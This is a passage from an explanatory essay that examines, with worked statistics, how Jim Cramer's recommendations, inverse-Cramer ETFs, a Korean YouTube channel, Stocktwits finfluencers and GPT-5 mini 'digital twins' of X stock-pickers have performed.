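Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari write that the returns after "sell" recommendations become significantly positive by day 20. Their plain 20-day averages are negative for both groups of stocks, though not distinguishable from zero. Featured stocks with a negative recommendation had lost 0.29% after one day and 0.83% after 20 days. For negative calls in the Lightning Round and brief mentions, the losses were 0.16% and 0.25%.

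The positive result applies to the briefly mentioned stocks. It comes from a regression, a statistical model that allows for several influences at once, including how the stock had moved in the previous ten days. The result therefore means that these stocks did better than others in a similar position, but their owners didn't necessarily make money by ignoring Cramer.

The choice of benchmark probably causes some of the disagreement. Cramer tends to say "sell" after a stock has fallen, and Bolster and colleagues found an average abnormal return of −3.24% in the 30 days before these calls. A benchmark estimated from a bad year sets expected returns too low, so an ordinary month afterwards looks like a recovery. If the benchmark comes from companies of similar size, the usual tendency of losing stocks to keep underperforming will look like a lasting effect of Cramer's advice.

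Analysts may also deserve part of the credit. Stocks kept falling for months after the "sell" ratings that Womack studied. If Cramer often repeats recent downgrades, his "sell" picks would keep falling even if he added nothing. Whose idea it was doesn't matter to a viewer who owns the stock, but it does matter when judging Cramer's skill, and none of these studies resolves the question.

Engelberg and colleagues reported a weak first reaction to "sell" calls, which is consistent with this. If those calls create little price pressure, any decline that follows is more likely to reflect news, momentum or analysis than the broadcast.

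### Cramer's own portfolio

Cramer has also publicly managed a real-money portfolio, Action Alerts PLUS, which started in August 2001 with about $3 million and became a charitable trust in March 2005, when *Mad Money* began. Hartley and Olson found that it gained 64% from its start to March 2016, or 3.38% a year. The S&P 500 gained 126% over the same period with dividends reinvested, or 5.59% a year.

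Dividends account for most of the gap. The trust gave its dividends to charity, so they couldn't compound. Hartley and Olson therefore give a second benchmark, which gained 70%, or 3.60% a year, only about 0.2 points a year more than Cramer. They describe it as a group of S&P 500 stocks whose dividends aren't reinvested, but 70% is the rise in the index's level, with no dividends counted.

TheStreet, which sold subscriptions to the portfolio, chose a benchmark in between. According to Kiplinger's *Jim Cramer's Stock Picks Stink*, it was the index plus dividends received but not reinvested. That is the fairest of the three benchmarks if the portfolio's published return includes the dividends it gave away. Otherwise, the 70% figure is the fairest. Cramer trailed all three, by amounts ranging from trivial to serious.

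Hartley and Olson mainly blame caution. The portfolio often held a lot of cash, and it moved about 0.95% for every 1% move in the market. Their own figures suggest that this cost very little. The S&P 500 beat safe investments by roughly 4.3% a year over the period, so having 5% less exposure to it cost about:

0.05 × 4.3% ≈ 0.2 percentage points a year

The portfolio gained a total of 27% in its first nine years, to the end of 2010, while the index gained 24%. Anyone who had studied only that period would have concluded that Cramer matched the market. The shortfall came later. From the end of 2010 until March 2016, the portfolio gained only 29%, while the index gained 82%.

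Chance could still explain the result. The yearly gap between the portfolio and the index had a standard deviation of 5.64 points, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for the average over 14.7 years. The average gap was 2.2 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. Hartley and Olson's simplest estimate of alpha, −2.38% a year, is significant only at the 10% level. When they allowed for several other factors, including the tendency of profitable, stable companies to do well, alpha became +2.15%, which is not distinguishable from zero either.

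The portfolio's return also depends on how much Cramer put into each stock, when he sold and how much cash he kept, so it doesn't measure the broadcast picks alone. The portfolio contained many of the stocks he recommended on television, but he made thousands of calls and couldn't own them all. A viewer who buys a stock after a broadcast doesn't follow his decisions about size or timing.

The announcement effect can also push the portfolio's return in either direction. If the portfolio already owned a stock when Cramer praised it on television, it gained from the jump. According to Hartley and Olson, CNBC's rules bar him from trading a stock for five days after recommending it on the show, so the portfolio couldn't sell at the peak. When the portfolio was buying, subscribers learned of each trade in advance. They could buy first, which raised the price the portfolio paid and gave them part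 of the gain from any good pick.

### Betting against Cramer

Investors on Twitter have long joked that the way to get rich is to do the opposite of whatever Cramer says. In October 2022, Matthew Tuttle's firm, Tuttle Capital Management, applied to launch an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose shares trade like a stock, to do just that (Fortune, 2022). The Inverse Cramer Tracker ETF (SJIM) began trading on 2 March 2023 alongside a sister fund, LJIM, that bought what Cramer liked. By the second afternoon, investors had traded 30 times as many shares of SJIM as of LJIM, according to ETF.com's *Odds & Ends*.

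Neither fund lasted a year. The pro-Cramer fund had attracted only $1.3 million when Tuttle's firm announced that it would stop trading on 11 September 2023. Fortune (2023) put its gain since March at 2.2% and the inverse fund's loss at about 4.4%. In January 2024 the firm announced that it would close the inverse fund too (ETF.com, *Inverse Jim Cramer ETF Shuttered*, 2024). *Second ETF inspired by Jim Cramer closing* (InvestmentNews) reported that the inverse fund had $2.4 million in assets, had lost 15% and would last trade on 13 February.

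It is tempting to conclude that Cramer was right after all, but the fund's loss doesn't show that. The S&P 500 rose by about 23% between the launch and the January announcement. A fund that bet against the whole index, resetting its position each day, would have lost roughly:

1 ÷ 1.23 − 1 ≈ −19%

Interest on its cash would have reduced that to about 15% at the rates of the time. The inverse fund therefore did about as badly as a bet against the American stock market as a whole.

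The first six months fit the joke a little better. The index rose by about 10% between March and late August 2023, and the pro-Cramer fund trailed it by almost eight points. But a fund holding 25 stocks with typical daily swings would have a standard error of about 5.5 points over that time. A few giant technology companies also drove much of the index's rise, so a fund that split its money evenly among many stocks would probably have trailed it whoever chose them.

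Tuttle blamed the inverse fund's failure on the "Magnificent 7", which include Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Cramer had recommended them, and they soared. Tuttle told Benzinga that their gains should have left the fund down about 75%, and he attributed its smaller loss to Cramer's other picks. That figure is implausible, since the fund would have needed to bet almost everything against the few stocks that rose most.

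These funds are also weak evidence about how *Mad Money*'s picks have performed since 2020, when Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari's data end. The funds ran for less than a year, and their managers had to decide which of Cramer's many opinions to follow and for how long.

The joke about doing the opposite of what Cramer recommends assumes that his picks reliably do badly. Such picks would be as useful as ones that reliably did well, because investors could reverse them, and being wrong that consistently takes information. If Cramer's picks do about as well as similar stocks after the first day, betting against them also earns about nothing, even before trading costs.

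The version of the bet with some support in the data is much narrower. It means selling a featured stock short at the next day's close, buying an index fund at the same time to cancel out the market's movements, and closing both positions within a month. If Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari's figures are right as they stand, the average gain is 0.73% over 19 trading days. A single stock's abnormal return over that time has a standard deviation of about 10.9%, so the bet would succeed with a probability of:

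Φ(0.73 ÷ 10.9) ≈ 53%

That is before commissions and the fee for borrowing the shares, and it assumes none of the 0.73% comes from an error in the benchmark.

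## What stock recommendations on social media show

Social media gives researchers far more stock picks to study than television does, but it is harder to tell when each pick reached the public and whether any are missing. *Mad Money* has one host and a fixed time slot, while thousands of people recommend stocks online at all hours. Other users repost the recommendations for days, and authors can often edit or delete a post after seeing how the stock did.

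### When does an online pick start?

Suppose someone with 2,000 followers recommends a stock on Tuesday morning at $20.00, and the price doesn't move. On Wednesday afternoon an account with a million followers reposts the recommendation, and the stock closes at $20.80. A scorer who starts from Tuesday's close counts the 4% rise as a success, although it is a delayed announcement effect. To exclude it, the scorer would have to track reposts and treat each one from a large account as a new publication.

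Researchers date a post by its timestamp. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) measured returns on Stocktwits posts from the first market close after each one appeared. *Talking to Digital Twins* (Bowles, Duch and Sorescu, 2026) studied X (formerly Twitter) and moved anything posted after 3:30 p.m. to the next trading day. For a post at 3:59 p.m., measurement under the first rule starts one minute later, before most followers can have bought, so much of the price jump may count towards the poster's score. Under the second rule, it starts a day later.

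Software can also mistake ordinary language for a stock pick. Bowles and colleagues first searched for stock-pickers on X using financial words and ticker symbols, but $ALL, $NOW and $CAR (Allstate, ServiceNow and Avis) kept turning up in posts that had nothing to do with shares. They instead chose accounts by hand from published lists. Such lists favour people who have already done well, but they finalised their own list in June 2025, six months before their test began, so results during the test couldn't affect who was on it.

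Deleted posts distort a record more than one might expect. If someone who picks at random deletes half of the misses, the visible hit rate rises from 50% to:

50 ÷ (50 + 25) ≈ 67%

The best safeguard is to save every post as it appears, with its original wording.

Even complete records can mislead when there are thousands of them. The swindler with 1,024 letters planned the deception, but the same result can occur by chance on social media. Kakhbod and colleagues studied 29,475 accounts. If that many accounts each made ten independent calls by tossing a coin, about 29 would get all ten right.

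### A Korean YouTube channel

Kim (2023), in *Information Content of Financial Youtube Channel*, studied 3PROTV, a popular South Korean channel on which financial experts discuss the market. Kim collected 500 automatic transcripts from August to November 2022, combined those from the same day, and used a list of Korean financial words to score each day's tone:

tone = (positive words − negative words) ÷ (positive words + negative words)

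A day with 60 positive words and 90 negative ones scores −0.2. Kim then counted every company named more than twice that day as a negative mention. The sample contained 13 positive mentions and 54 negative ones.

Stocks that the channel mentioned positively had already risen, with a spike just before the mention, and then fell steeply. Those it mentioned negatively began to do badly around the time of the mention and kept doing badly. Kim concluded that the negative mentions contained new information, while the good news was probably already public.

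That fits the evidence that analysts' "sell" ratings are more informative than their "buy" ratings, but Kim's method is crude. It counted praise for a company on a gloomy day as a negative mention. Some videos may also have come out after the market closed, so any fall that day came before the video and may have been why the experts discussed the stock. The later decline is harder to explain that way. With the daily swings of 2.5% from earlier examples, though, the average 20-day return has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for the 54 negative mentions and 3.1 for the 13 positive ones. Both would be larger if stocks mentioned on the same day tended to move together.

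Kim also found that the Korean market tended to rise two days after the channel's tone was more positive than its recent average. One YouTube channel is unlikely to move a whole national market, so this is probably not an announcement effect. But a trading rule based on the tone beat the market by 11.5% to 23.6% in about three months, before costs, which is too good to accept without a test on later data, and Kim did not report one.

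### How many accounts can pick stocks?

Kakhbod and colleagues studied a far larger sample, 72 million Stocktwits posts from before February 2018. The financial data company Bloomberg had used software to label each post positive, negative or neutral. For each account, Kakhbod and colleagues averaged the abnormal returns over the 20 trading days after its posts, reversing the sign for negative posts. The average account scored −0.67%.

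Most individual scores are weak evidence of skill, because the median standard error was 2.86 percentage points. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore estimated how skill is distributed across all the accounts. They treated each score as the account's true alpha plus luck, and found the mixture of positive, zero and negative alphas that best reproduced the scores. In the December 2024 version of the paper, about 28% of accounts are "skilled" (positive alpha), 17% "unskilled" (zero) and 55% "antiskilled" (negative). Their 2023 estimates were almost the same, at 28%, 16% and 56%. *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by the Swiss Finance Institute, still gives 28% for the skilled group and reports that following the antiskilled accounts would leave an investor 2.3% a month behind the market.

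Some of the estimates are hard to believe. About 5% of all accounts belong to a group with an average alpha of 8.14% a month, which compounds to more than 150% a year. The model may be mistaking luck for skill because it treats an account's results as more independent than they are. Suppose someone praises the same stock on five consecutive days. The five 20-day returns overlap almost completely, with an average correlation of about 0.9, so treating them as independent understates the standard error by a factor of at least:

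√(1 + 4 × 0.9) ≈ 2.1

Kakhbod and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for different accounts posting at the same time, but that adjustment doesn't correct for one account repeating itself. Underestimating luck would make both the skilled and antiskilled groups look larger than they are, but it wouldn't easily explain why the antiskilled group is twice as large. Luck also can't explain everything, because in the 2023 version a contrarian strategy earned 1.2% a month on data not used to design it.

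"Antiskilled" may also be a misleading name. Scoring usually starts after any price jump, so if the price then falls back, even a random pick can have a negative alpha. The users' followers can't have caused most of these jumps, since the median account had only ten. But many users with small followings may praise a stock on the day that a crowd is already buying it. Kakhbod and colleagues found that unskilled and antiskilled accounts were most active around price peaks, after a rise and before a fall. Many of these users may have recommended stocks too late, which would be bad for anyone who acted on their picks but doesn't mean they misjudged the companies.

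### The accounts people follow

Kakhbod and colleagues found that accounts with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. If followers rewarded good advice, skilled accounts would have the largest audiences instead. The follower counts are from February 2018, after the last of the posts.

Frequent posting seems to be part of the reason. Accounts with 1% more posts had about 0.7% more followers, but frequent posters were less likely to be skilled. This fits the earlier example of a commentator who gains followers because the public includes the first price jump when judging picks, but it fits equally well with people following whoever entertains them.

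Kakhbod and colleagues argue that users could recognise skilled accounts by their behaviour but fail to do so. Skilled accounts posted less, made more negative comments and were less inclined to chase stocks that had just risen. However, these clues are weak, and a user who noticed them would still have trouble finding a good stock-picker. They estimate that an account that only chased recent price moves was just three percentage points or so less likely to be skilled than one that never did. An account with only positive posts was about six points less likely to be skilled than one with only negative posts.

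### Interviewing imitation influencers

Posts show only the opinions that people choose to publish. Someone who never mentions a stock may have no opinion of it, or may have one that followers would find boring. Bowles and colleagues tried to fill this gap with "digital twins", AI imitations of 81 people and organisations that post about stocks on X. Each account had at least 5,000 followers, and the median had about 36,000.

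The twins were not separately trained models. Bowles and colleagues gave one language model, almost always OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, an account's profile and recent posts, allowed it to search the web, and told it to answer as that account would. On 50 trading days between December 2025 and March 2026, they asked the twins about 429 large American companies. The model scored each stock from 0 (strong sell) to 100 (strong buy). Bowles and colleagues counted 65 or more as a buy and 35 or less as a sell, and summarised the answers as:

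net buy share = share of buys − share of sells

On average, 74 twins gave an answer about each stock each day. If 15 said buy, 4 said sell and the rest were neutral, the net buy share would be (15 − 4) ÷ 74, or about 15%.

When a real account recommended a stock and its twin gave a clear, well-supported answer on the same day, the two agreed 91.5% of the time. Bowles and colleagues compare this with 50%, which is too low because if 90% of the posts and 90% of the answers were buys, they would agree 82% of the time even if they were unrelated. The model may also have read the post it was supposed to match. A better test used interviews with the twins from the five trading days before an account first recommended a stock. The twins leaned towards the later recommendation by 5.3 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 2.6 points for other stocks, so the imitation captures only a little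 about the accounts.

### Public posts and unpublished answers

Bowles and colleagues then tested which opinions predicted returns. Only 15% of stock-days (one stock on one day) had a public recommendation from any of the accounts. The table shows how much better a stock did relative to the S&P 500 for each ten-point increase in net buy share. The figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets, and are adjusted for the stock's recent return and volatility.

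| Source of the opinion | Stock-days | After 5 trading days | After 10 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 3,251 | −0.003 (0.025) | 0.003 (0.016) |
| Interviews about the same stocks on the same days | 3,251 | 0.134 (0.100) | 0.312 (0.132) |
| Interviews about stocks with no post that day | 18,159 | 0.242 (0.114) | 0.503 (0.218) |

The public recommendations predicted nothing detectable. The interview answers did better, especially for stocks that nobody in the group had posted about that day.

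The first row is hard to compare with the other two, because a typical stock-day with a public post had only one. A single buy gives a net buy share of 100% and a single sell gives −100%, a difference of 20 ten-point steps. After ten days, the gap between a public buy and a public sell was therefore about:

20 × 0.003 = 0.06 percentage points

The standard error is 20 × 0.016, or 0.32 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.7. If these people's buys truly beat the market by 2% over 100 trading days and their sells trailed it by as much, the gap after ten days would be about 0.4 points, well inside that range. The posts may therefore have been worthless or have reflected a useful amount of skill.

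### Does publication weaken a pick, or does selection?

Publication could explain why the posts predicted nothing. Scoring started at the close, by which time the price may already have reflected whatever the posts revealed. Nobody outside the project saw the interview answers, so they couldn't move prices. In that respect they resemble the private picks suggested earlier as a control, although the answers came from a language model.

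The other possibility is selection, in which people may post about stocks that are already popular and have little left to gain. Posts were concentrated during the study, with 61 of the 429 companies receiving none and the 54 most discussed averaging 147 each. Kim's positive mentions and the return-chasing accounts on Stocktwits also suggest that people often praise a stock after it has risen.

The second row of the table covers the same stocks on the same days as the public posts, yet the interview answers still had some predictive value after ten days, so neither publicity nor a poor choice of stocks had made those returns completely unpredictable. But prices could have reflected the information in the posts and not the information in the other twins' answers, so both explanations remain possible.

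Bowles and colleagues emphasise that the interviews worked best where there were no posts. The difference between the last two rows is 0.19 points after ten days. Treating the estimates as independent, its standard error is:

√(0.132² + 0.218²) ≈ 0.25

The difference is smaller than its standard error, so there is no good evidence that a public post made the interview answers less useful.

A simpler explanation for the posts' failure is that a single opinion is noisier than an average of 74. If the twins' errors were independent, averaging would reduce them by a factor of about 8.6 (√74). The real reduction must be smaller because the same model wrote all the answers. A fairer test would compare each post with the answer from that account's own twin. To measure the effect of publication, researchers would also need the price just before each post.

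Company size also complicates the comparison. The most discussed companies were worth $630 billion on average and the least discussed $39 billion. When Bowles and colleagues gave larger companies more weight, the interview answers no longer predicted returns. The interview answers may have predicted returns better for unposted stocks partly because those companies were smaller.

### What the language model could have known

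Lv had to check that language models weren't relying on later events learned in training. Bowles and colleagues saved every answer before the period over which they measured returns, so later events can't explain their results. But the model could still have used anything it found online at the time, including news and professional analysts' ratings. When asking about each stock, the researchers told it to draw on its "general knowledge of market conditions".

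The successful predictions may therefore have come from the model or its sources rather than from the influencers' views. Bowles and colleagues checked whether the answers reflected particular accounts. After removing each day's average answer, they could match a set of answers to the right account 10.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% by chance. But that test used questions about the economy and the market as a whole. It would be more relevant to ask the same model about the same stocks without describing any account. If those answers predicted returns equally well, imitating the influencers would have added nothing to the predictions.

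Much of the predictive power also came from favouring the right industries. Bowles and colleagues repeatedly swapped the twins' answers between companies in the same broad industry, so a bank might be given the answers about another financial company. The swapped answers still had 57% of the original effect after ten days. The rest was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.027), but 50 trading days contain only five separate ten-day periods. A model that favoured the right industries that winter by luck could look skilled in all five.
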